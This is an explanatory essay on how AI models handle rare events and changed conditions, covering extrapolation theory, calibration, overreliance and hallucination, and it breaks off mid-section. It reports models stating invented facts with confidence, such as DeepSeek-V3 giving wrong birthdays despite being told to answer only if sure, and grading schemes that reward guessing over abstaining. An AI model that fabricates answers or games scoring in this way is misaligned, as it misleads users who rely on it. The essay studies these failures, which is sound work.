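# Confident AI outputs on rare events and new conditions, and how they lead people to rely on AI too much

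## What rare events, new regimes and overreliance are

AI models learn from past cases, and most of them answer just as readily when a new case is unlike any they learned from. In *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), Pew Research Center had a language model answer polls in place of people. The model put President Donald Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026. The real figures, from Pew's surveys of US adults, were 37% in January and 34% in April.

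A synthetic respondent is a language model answering a questionnaire as a person described to it. Pew based each one on the profile of a real panel member, which makes it a "digital twin". A reader who saw the 46% in a chart could not have told it from a good estimate. How often models make such errors, whether their output gives any warning, and how people use the results are separate questions, and each needs a few definitions.

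### Inside and outside the training data

Interpolation is predicting for a case within the range and conditions of the cases a model learned from, and extrapolation is predicting for a case outside them. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) gives a simple example. Suppose a linear model estimates that one more year of schooling raises annual income by $1,000. The same formula gives an increase of $10,000 for ten more years and $50,000 for fifty, even though fifty more years of schooling is absurd.

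Somewhere between one year and fifty, the answer comes to depend on the assumption of a straight line instead of on data. King and Zeng call this model dependence. They compare the predictions that two models make for a new case when both fit the observed data about equally well. If both models have bounded slopes, the predictions differ by at most roughly (L₁ + L₂) × distance, where L₁ and L₂ are the bounds and the distance runs from the new case to the centre of the data. This is an upper limit, so predictions for a distant case can differ widely but don't have to. Choosing the model more carefully does not help, because only data near the new case could show which model is right, and nobody has those data.

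With one variable, it is easy to see where the data end. With many, statisticians check whether a new case lies inside the convex hull of the training cases. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region enclosed by a rubber band pulled tight around them. In any number of dimensions, it is the set of all weighted averages of the training cases xᵢ. A new case x lies inside if x = Σ αᵢxᵢ for some nonnegative weights αᵢ that sum to 1.

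The test catches unusual combinations of values that checking each variable separately would miss. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a clinical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom all the Hispanic patients are aged 30 to 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient is within the overall age range but outside the hull.

Yousefzadeh and Cao then ran the test on real social data. In a standard census dataset for predicting income, 52% of the 16,281 test cases fell outside the hull of the 32,561 training cases. For about 7%, no training case had the same combination of gender, race, country of origin, type of employer and marital status. One of these was an unmarried 55-year-old manager from Thailand with a master's degree. Her closest match in the training data, once the search allowed a different occupation, was a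 26-year-old Thai office worker. The share outside the hull was 54% in a set of credit records and about 15% in health records of US veterans with HIV. These figures measure how often a model has to extrapolate, but Yousefzadeh and Cao did not measure whether predictions outside the hull were worse.

That omission matters because, when data have many dimensions, the hull test places nearly every new case outside the training cases, even if nothing in the world has changed. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely lies inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is below it. That threshold is roughly 670,000 cases for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. Volume in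 high dimensions concentrates near the edge, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes, so new points tend to fall outside the hull. The outer tenth of a disc's radius holds 19% of its area, while the outer tenth of a 100-dimensional ball's radius holds more than 99.99% of its volume.

Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues also tried the test on the internal representation of a trained image network, using only 30 of its 512 dimensions. They found 14% of test digits and at most 1% of test photographs inside the hull. Networks still classify images like these well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that falling outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will perform.

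This explanation fits the veterans' records less well. They have 23 features, for which the formula requires only about 126 cases, and the training set held 838,860, so dimension alone can hardly explain the 15%. A likelier reason is that medical measurements are not spread evenly through a ball, and a few very sick people lie far from everyone else. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe a badly underweight 59-year-old man with a kidney filtration rate of 5, where anything under 60 suggests disease. The nearest point on the hull had a rate of 88.

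*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer from 128 numbers per image to eight or even four, with almost no loss of accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lie inside the hull of the training images. Compression can mislead, though. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that eight common methods for reducing data to two dimensions lose the fact that each corner of a hypercube lies outside the hull of the others. The network could still classify images from Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed numbers, so they must have kept most of what the decision needed, which partly answers this concern. Closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, and this is the more useful finding.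 The networks were small and the images simple, so how far this carries over to larger models is an open question.

Closeness also helps with an older objection to the hull test. Phil Schrodt pointed out, in a comment on King and Zeng's work, that a new case can lie inside the hull but in a large hole with no data. King and Zeng (2007), in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, reply that such holes take up a tiny part of the possible space. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because real cases need not spread evenly over that space. They advise adding a distance measure, the Gower distance, which takes the difference between two cases on each variable, divides it by that variable's range, and averages the results. An analyst can then count how many training cases lie near the new one. On this view, extrapolation is a matter of degree, and the hull is one rough cutoff.

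### Rare events and new regimes

A case can be unfamiliar because it seldom happens or because the world has changed. A rare event is an outcome that can occur under existing conditions but appears seldom or never in the training data. One example, from Pew's report on topical questions, is the sharp rise in President George W. Bush's approval after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a new regime, the relation between inputs and outcomes differs from the one in the training data. In an example from the same report, Democrats and Republicans switched places in how they viewed the social media platform Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it.

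More data of the old kind can help with rare events, but not with a new regime. A longer run of approval polls, covering more presidents and more crises, would probably contain other sudden jumps that a model could learn from. One of King and Zeng's remedies is to collect more observations close to the case in question, though this is not always possible and does not help with an event that has no precedent. For views of X, a thousand more surveys from before the purchase would only make the estimate more precise, and it would still be wrong because the relation has changed. Finding the new relation requires data from after the change or a theory that predicts it.

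Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Statisticians distinguish two kinds that closely match rare events and new regimes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. A new regime is a concept shift. A rare event often comes with a covariate shift, as when a heatwave brings temperatures that hardly appear in the training data.

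The hull test uses only inputs, so it cannot detect a new regime in which the same inputs have a different right answer. A 45-year-old Democrat in Ohio has the same age, party and state before and after the sale of Twitter, and is therefore just as far inside the hull, but the right answer has changed. The error on presidential approval looks similar. Pew found the largest decline among Republicans, so party still predicted approval, but less strongly than before.

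For language models, the date of the change also matters. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Pew found that misses were especially common where circumstances had developed after the cutoff, but they also occurred in other cases, so having relevant data evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is how certain an output appears to be. It comes in three forms: the internal probability, which the model computes for each possible answer and users seldom see; a stated number, such as "90% sure" in a chatbot's reply; and wording, which ranges from "certainly" to "perhaps". The forms can be inconsistent. For example, a model may compute a low probability for an answer and still state it as fact. Abstention is declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

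Most chatbot users have to judge an answer by its wording. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that assertive phrasing, citations and tidy structure lead people to mistake polish for reliability. In a synthetic poll, the closest equivalent to wording is the "not sure" option. Real people chose it about four times as often as synthetic respondents did, according to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, the summary of the same project. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, because a synthetic "not sure" is a guess about what a person would answer. A model might make that guess badly even if its confidence closely matches its own chances of error.

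Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Both are properties of a group of answers, and both can change depending on which answers are in the group.

Take 1,000 cases. A model gets 95% of the 990 familiar ones right and 20% of the 10 rare ones. Overall accuracy is

(990 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 942.5 / 1,000 = 94.25%.

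Suppose the model attaches a confidence of 94% to every answer. Averaged over all cases, it looks almost perfectly calibrated, but it is underconfident by one point on the familiar cases and overconfident by 74 points on the rare ones. Even if it got all ten rare cases wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 94.05%.

A small sample is enough to reveal the problem if somebody first separates the rare cases from the rest. If the model really were 94% accurate on rare cases, the chance of it getting two or fewer out of ten right would be below one in a hundred million. The hard part is knowing in advance which cases are rare.

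Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar split in practice in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One synthetic method came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Comparing a good result with the worst miss reveals little about the typical gap, and the work comes from a survey vendor. Trump's approval was the easy question here, but Pew's synthetic poll got it wrong, so which cases count as familiar seems to depend on the system and the date as well as the question.

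### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with an output, such as accepting it, checking it or setting it aside. Ibrahim and colleagues insist on this distinction, which matters because people also rely on systems to save time or effort. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output when checking it or using one's own judgement would have done better. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Looking up the cases would have exposed the mistake.

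Some definitions leave out the last condition. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) defines overreliance as "accepting wrong AI output" and underreliance, the opposite failure, as "discarding useful AI after seeing it err". This shorter definition of overreliance is easier to measure, but it doesn't distinguish bad luck from bad judgement.

Suppose a user in the 1,000-case example would get 70% right on her own, on familiar and rare cases alike, and has no time to check the model's answers. On the familiar cases she should accept those answers, because she will then have about 940 right instead of 693. Around 50 of the answers she accepts will still be wrong, but her high trust is justified, so accepting them isn't overreliance. On the ten rare cases, accepting the model's answers is overreliance, because she gets two right instead of the seven she would have got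 on her own.

She needs a way to tell the rare cases from the rest. If the model's confidence fell on the rare cases, she could handle those herself and accept its other answers. But the model reports 94% confidence on every answer, so she can't, and accepting everything (942.5 right) still beats accepting nothing (700). Accepting everything is sensible given what she knows, but she would still go wrong on the rare cases. She would also be slow to find out, because only one case in a hundred is rare. If one bad failure then led her to stop using the model, she would be underrelying on it and would lose about 240 correct answers.

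### Three claims to test

The general suspicion about AI outputs on rare events and new conditions combines three claims: that models perform poorly in these cases, that they are overconfident, and that people rely on them too much. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, lists failures in novel or underrepresented situations and overconfidence as separate reasons for doubt. A model can perform poorly on new cases yet report low confidence, and people can accept a wrong answer despite clear warnings.

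The claim of failure is that models do worse on rare events and in new regimes. Testing it means comparing accuracy on those cases with accuracy on familiar ones. The best evidence comes from an out-of-sample test, which uses outcomes the model cannot have seen, such as the result of an election held after its answers were fixed. It also matters how well people or a simple forecasting rule do on the same cases, because unusual cases may be hard for everyone. Showing that a case lies outside the convex hull does not show that the model fails on it.

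The claim of undiminished confidence is that a model's confidence does not fall when its accuracy does. To test this, researchers need a confidence figure for each answer, and they need to report calibration separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases. A weaker claim, that confidence falls but by far less than accuracy, is probably more important in practice. For example, accuracy might drop from 95% to 20% while confidence drops only from 95% to 80%.

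The claim of undue acceptance is that people take the poor outputs as good. Testing this claim requires experiments in which people decide whether to follow an answer, and a measure of how well the same or similar people do without it. To show that confidence is the cause, an experimenter has to vary it at random while keeping the wrong answer the same. Pew's comparison of 46% with 37% and 34% is good evidence of failure on that question, but it can't show whether anyone would have believed the 46%, because no readers took part.

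## Theory: what trained models predict outside their data

A trained model is a formula, so it gives an answer for any input, however far that input is from the training data. Far from the data, the answer depends on the kind of formula. Suppose several models are trained on the curve y = x² at the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and then predict y at x = 20, where the correct value is 400.

### Beyond the last data point

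A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is above 9.5. For each new case, it predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same group. If the top group holds only x = 10, with an outcome of 100, the tree predicts 100 at x = 20 and at x = 2,000. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it can't predict more than the largest training outcome either. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, found a similar limit in TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data.

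Outside their data, the predictions of many other networks continue in a straight line. These networks are built from ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With one input, a unit's graph is a line with one bend, flat on one side and sloped on the other. A network with a single layer of these units adds up the bent lines, so its prediction is a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit, and the final segment continues indefinitely.

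Suppose the last segment of the network's fit to the x² curve runs through the training cases at x = 9 and x = 10, where y is 81 and 100. The line rises by 19 for each step in x, so the network predicts 290 at x = 20, where the true value is 400. Along this line, the true value minus the prediction is (x − 9)(x − 10). The error is 0.25 at x = 9.5, between the two cases, and 2 at x = 11, less than 2% of the true value. It grows to 110 at x = 20 (28%) and 8,190 at x = 100 (82%).

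More data from the same range would barely improve predictions outside it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 12 ReLU units on x² with between 5 and 150 training points. The extra points cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the networks learned better places for their bends. But even a network that fit the curve perfectly up to x = 10 would continue in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 20. It would therefore predict 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400.

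Far enough from the data, any ReLU network's predictions follow a straight line in each direction, but the last bend could lie a long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the straight part usually starts near the data. They proved that a two-layer network's predictions approach a straight line in every direction from the origin, with the remaining error in the slope shrinking in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but ordinary networks behaved the same way in their experiments. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range, and the networks failed to match quadratic, cosine and square-root curves there. The theorem covers only ReLU, but Rocha and colleagues report that a network with GELU, a smoother activation function, also made wrong predictions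 on both sides of its data.

For photographs and text, which have thousands of dimensions, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often drifted towards one constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single answer the network could give if it ignored its input. That answer is the average outcome in the training data for a network trained on squared error, and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

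Kang and colleagues saw this trend across eight datasets and traced it to how signals pass through a network. During training, each layer comes to respond mainly to a few patterns in the numbers it receives. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and after training these combine to give roughly the best single answer. The trend has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to mislead the network.

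On the x² curve, a network that drifted in this way would predict about 35, the average of the eleven training outcomes. But Kang and colleagues did not test curves with one input, and for those the straight line better describes what a network predicts. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues used larger and larger numbers, while Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise to them or swapped photographs for sketches, which made the inputs stranger without making them larger. Social data can be unfamiliar in either way. A record inflation rate is higher than any before it, while a new type of household is an unusual combination of ordinary values.

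### Two rules that fit the same data

Even a very flexible network may not learn that the rule is x². A well-known theorem guarantees that some network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but only inside a bounded region, as *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) points out. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes the problem to the flexibility of neural networks, which assume almost nothing about the process behind the data and so have little basis for predictions outside the data's range.

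Aguilar and colleagues give an example in which the data don't determine the rule. For x between 1 and 2, the rules y = x² and y = 4^(x−1) give similar values. Both give 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they give 2.25 and 2. At x = 10, they give 100 and 262,144.

In the experiment, the true rule was x² with random noise. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of both x and y, which suits x², had an average error of 1.0% inside the training range and 3.2% for x between 2 and 10. A fit to the logarithm of y alone, which suits the exponential rule, had an error of 3.2% inside the range and more than 9,999% outside it. A careful analyst might have spotted the better fit here, but nobody could have done so reliably if the gap between the two errors inside the range had been smaller or the data noisier.

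Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can do. Let n be the number of training cases, ε the typical gap between the two rules on those cases, and σ the size of the noise. Whatever test an analyst applies to the data, for at least one of the two rules the chance of recognising it when it is true is no more than

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is a hundredth of the noise, 100 cases give at most 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% takes more than 100,000 cases. Checking the model on held-out data from the same range is one of the tests that the limit covers. Assuming that the true rule is smooth doesn't help either, because both rules are smooth.

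D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training task is underspecified when many different models do equally well on it. Training still produces one of them, but the model's design and the tendencies of the training method determine which one, because the data cannot.

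A new regime is the extreme case. A rule that changes only after the data end fits the old data exactly as well as one that never changes, so the gap ε is zero and the limit is Φ(0), or 50%. Someone using only surveys from before the sale of Twitter could therefore do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether the parties would swap views of the platform.

Evidence from beyond the old range can distinguish between rules that fit the existing data equally well, and sometimes very little of it is enough. In the numerical example, the two rules give 9 and 16 at x = 3, and the noise was only 0.2, so a single observation there would be enough to tell them apart. Data from several settings can also help if the relation holds in some of them and fails in others.

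### Why predictions shrink towards the average

Rare extremes cause trouble even when nothing has changed and the model has learned all that its inputs can tell it. Many models learn by minimising squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. Suppose that cases with the same inputs x can have different outcomes Y, and that the model predicts a number c for all of them. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

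E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − c)².

The first part is the spread of outcomes among cases with the same inputs x, and it does not depend on c. The second part is zero when c equals E[Y | x], the average outcome for those inputs. Squared-error training therefore pushes the prediction towards this average.

Now let the inputs leave a 20% chance of an extreme value of 100 and an 80% chance of 10. The best prediction is

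0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28,

and 28 never happens. Its expected squared error is 1,296, compared with 1,620 for always predicting 10 and 6,480 for always predicting 100. When the extreme value does occur, the prediction is 72 too low, and the rest of the time it is 18 too high.

This is shrinkage, and it happens even when the model is working correctly. Among all the cases with a prediction of 28, the average outcome is 28. The prediction misleads people when they read it as what will actually happen rather than as an average. The variance of outcomes equals the variance of the conditional averages plus the average variance left over, so ideal predictions vary less than outcomes unless the inputs determine the outcome completely. If the inputs explain half of the variance, the standard deviation of the predictions is about 71% of that of the outcomes. A map of predicted incomes would then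 show too few very poor and very rich districts, and in weather forecasting the same averaging can make a storm look weaker than it is.

More cases of the same kind would only confirm the odds of 20 to 80. Better inputs would help if they showed which cases would reach 100. If the inputs carry no usable information, the conditional average is the overall average. Kang and colleagues observed that the predictions of networks trained on squared error drift towards this constant. Changing the error measure can make matters worse. Minimising the absolute error gives the median, which is 10 here, so the extreme disappears from the predictions.

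A model can show that an extreme outcome is possible by predicting the probability of each outcome. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) describes this as a prominent approach to extrapolation. The user then sees, for example, a 20% chance of 100. But the model can hardly learn that probability from training data with few or no extreme values.

### Common tasks and common answers in language models

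Language models do predict whole distributions. In the longest phase of training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training method adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. But a user normally sees only one answer. A model that always picks the most likely answer favours common answers over rare ones, so given the 80 to 20 odds above, it would answer 10 every time.

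McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this training leaves traces even in tasks that have exactly one right answer. One trace concerns tasks. Networks generally do better at a task when they have seen more examples of it, so a language model should do worse on a rare task than on a common one that is no harder. Another trace concerns answers, and here the argument uses Bayes' rule:

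P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

When the task is to decode a message, only one output fits the input, so P(input | output) should be zero for all the others, and how common the right answer is should not matter. But a network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose the model's estimate of P(input | output) is 100 times higher for the right sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text. The model then assigns the wrong sentence ten times the probability of the right one.

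McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for all 25 possible shifts, but three are far more common on the internet: shift 1, the simplest; shift 3, which Julius Caesar used; and shift 13, which people use to hide spoilers in online forums. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly decoded 82% of sentences at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and at least 50% at shift 13, but less than 3% at every other shift.

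GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. At shift 13, it decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

Sorting tasks help test whether frequency is the cause. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time, and web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, where pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards is not much harder in itself. Accuracy doesn't always follow frequency, since GPT-4 did better on cipher shifts 1 and 3 than on shift 13, the most common. McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from a public collection of web text, which may differ from the text OpenAI used.

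The wrong answers were often good English. For one message at shift 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A tendency to produce probable text makes such errors likely, and a reader without the original could not have told from the wording that anything was wrong.

Later models did better, but unevenly. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o, which wrote out its steps when decoding. It decoded every English text correctly at shift 3, 80% at shift 6 and 68% at shift 9. On nonsense words, it scored 28%, 40% and 32% at the same shifts. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. A bias towards probable outputs would also explain the lower scores on nonsense words, because they are very improbable answers.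 With only 25 texts of each kind, the small differences between the nonsense scores mean little.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, while GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%. A gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter. The probability of the answer also still had a large effect. In decoding ciphers, accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

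o1-preview came out in September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The pattern is more informative. Training in reasoning greatly reduced the effect of rare tasks, yet it left much of the effect of rare answers. That second effect may matter more for estimating opinion or prices, where the surprising answer is often the important one.

### When models extrapolate well

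Models can extrapolate accurately if their structure matches the process that produced the data. For the curve y = x², taking logarithms of both variables gives a straight line, log y = 2 log x. A linear model fitted to these logarithms for positive values of x up to 10 then predicts the correct value, y = 400, at x = 20.

Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network, given enough data, learns a linear rule correctly everywhere if the training cases extend in every direction from the origin. When they left some directions out, for instance by holding one input constant, errors outside the data were much larger. A photo collection that shows camels only in deserts has this kind of gap.

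A network can also extrapolate on harder tasks if the nonlinear part of the problem is built into it. The length of the shortest route to a town can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to that neighbour and the length of the last road, then taking the smallest total. Xu and colleagues gave a network a built-in step that takes minimums, so it only had to learn addition, which is linear. It then predicted shortest routes well on road maps unlike those in its training, while a version that took sums instead of minimums did not.

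Changing a network's inputs can sometimes remove the need to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the curve sin(x) between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. When the same network received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs repeat every cycle, so their values between π and 3π matched those in the training range.

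One objection is that someone who supplies a sine wave as an input already knows the answer. Rocha and colleagues press this point, arguing that a model is right outside its data only if it computes the same kind of rule as the process, and that every known repair works because a person built in the right structure. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) likewise finds a basic limit in current networks and proposes combining them with symbolic models, which use explicit formulas. Such formulas often exist in physics, but nobody has an equation nearly as dependable for presidential approval or house prices.

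Other recent theory is more optimistic, but it aims for a bounded error rather than an exact rule. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error guarantees for polynomials and deep networks on test cases outside the training range. How far outside the guarantees hold depends on how regular the true function is. The paper also notes that trained networks in scientific computing often generalise much further than pessimistic theory would suggest. Both positions can hold at once. In the x² example, the straight line is never exact, but at x = 11, just past the data, its error is under 2%, which would be good enough for many purposes.

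Broad training may also bring new cases inside the training range. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on a huge variety of material may represent a new case much like familiar ones with a similar meaning. This depends on the breadth of the training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 that separated those digits cleanly but left 5 to 9 mixed together.

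*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) defines a new task as within reach if it is a known task changed by a transformation that also occurred in training. GPT-4 failed to decode shift 2, although the task looks easy by that standard because shift 2 is shift 1 applied twice and GPT-4 could decode shift 1. One obstacle to decoding it in two steps is that the first step produces gibberish, the kind of output on which GPT-4 did worst.

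Helping a model with the method can close some of this gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate instructions for language models. Some of these instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The gains were larger on uncommon shifts, though GPT-4o got worse at shift 10. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting the model run code, and a correct program for shift ciphers works equally well for all 25 shifts.

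## Theory: why confidence does not fall with accuracy

A ReLU network that predicts 290 where the true value is 400 outputs only a number, so its users have no reason to expect a warning. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible class. In many networks, the highest of these probabilities rises as cases become less familiar, when it would need to fall to warn users.

### Certainty that grows with distance

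A network classifier first computes a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If there are two classes and their scores differ by d, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose a network learns from cases with x between −2 and 2 that the two scores differ by 2x. At x = 2 the difference is 4 and the probability is 98.2%. If the same line continues to x = 10, far outside the training range, the difference is 20 and the probability is about 99.9999998%. If the two classes were equally common there, the model would be wrong half the time while reporting an error probability of about two in a billion.

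*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, in ReLU networks generally, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes the predicted probability of one class approach 100%.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each. A ray from the origin can't return to a region it has left, so it must eventually enter one and stay there. As the input then moves further from the data along the ray, the score with the largest slope increasingly exceeds the others, and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1, whether or not that class is correct. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

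A common correction called temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out cases. Confidence still approaches 100% as x grows. Dividing by 10 lowers the probability at x = 10 to 88%, but at x = 100 it is still 99.9999998%. Rejecting cases with low confidence does not help either, because the distant cases have the highest confidence.

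The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Incomes, prices and case counts more or less can, but pixel brightness can't. Kang and colleagues found that predictions for corrupted images drifted towards the frequency of each class, so confidence fell. Some classifiers also avoid the problem by design. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the training data, because its scores fade to zero with distance.

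*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes one fix, which is to add a class that means "none of these". The ordinary classes keep their usual scores, which are weighted sums of the features the network computes. The extra class's score is a weighted sum of the squares of those features, with positive weights. Because squares grow faster than the features themselves, the extra class eventually has the highest score far from the data.

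In the one-dimensional case, suppose the two ordinary classes have scores of 2x and 0, and the extra "none of these" class has a score of 0.5x² − 5. At x = 10, the scores are 20, 0 and 45, and the model chooses "none of these" with near certainty. At x = 4, which is twice as far out as any training case, the scores are 8, 0 and 3, and the model still assigns 99.3% probability to the first class.

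The guarantee thus covers only inputs that are far enough away. For nearer inputs, Rashid and colleagues also train the model on examples of unfamiliar data, which somebody has to choose in advance. Like the hull test, the extra class can't detect a new regime.

Rashid and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, which keeps internal numbers within bounds, because their scores can't grow without limit. Most language models use normalisation of this kind. A network with bounded scores can still give a wrong answer 99% confidence, but the theorem can't explain why.

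### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask why models would hallucinate even if their training text contained no errors. They start with pretraining, the long phase of next-word prediction.

Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of about 1/365. When it has to produce a sentence, it names one date and is almost certainly wrong. The model rightly gave that date a low probability, but the sentence reads just like one about Albert Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday,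 although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training data, which a method devised by Alan Turing can estimate from the facts that are present. The chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people who don't appear in the training data. A pretrained model that gives an answer as often as its training text does should therefore get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

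The peer-reviewed version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives a lower limit that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the limit is 18% for 100 million examples but less than 8% for one million. The rule of thumb that 20% of examples seen once means 20% of answers wrong therefore holds only for a very large training set.

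A model can avoid errors if δ is large. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but δ is large because its replies no longer match the text it learned from. This is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

The argument also does not explain some errors. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that networks are poor at storing lists of books and articles. An earlier version of their paper identifies distribution shift as another source of error, separate from missing facts.

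*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up study, identifies a limit that matters more for new conditions. The theorem extends a 2024 framework that defines a fact as any statement belonging to the distribution of training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. Last year's approval rating for a president would still count as a fact. The theory describes rare facts well but is of little use for facts that have gone out of date.

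### When guessing pays

Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 points and make about 90 errors, which don't lower its score.

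A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L).

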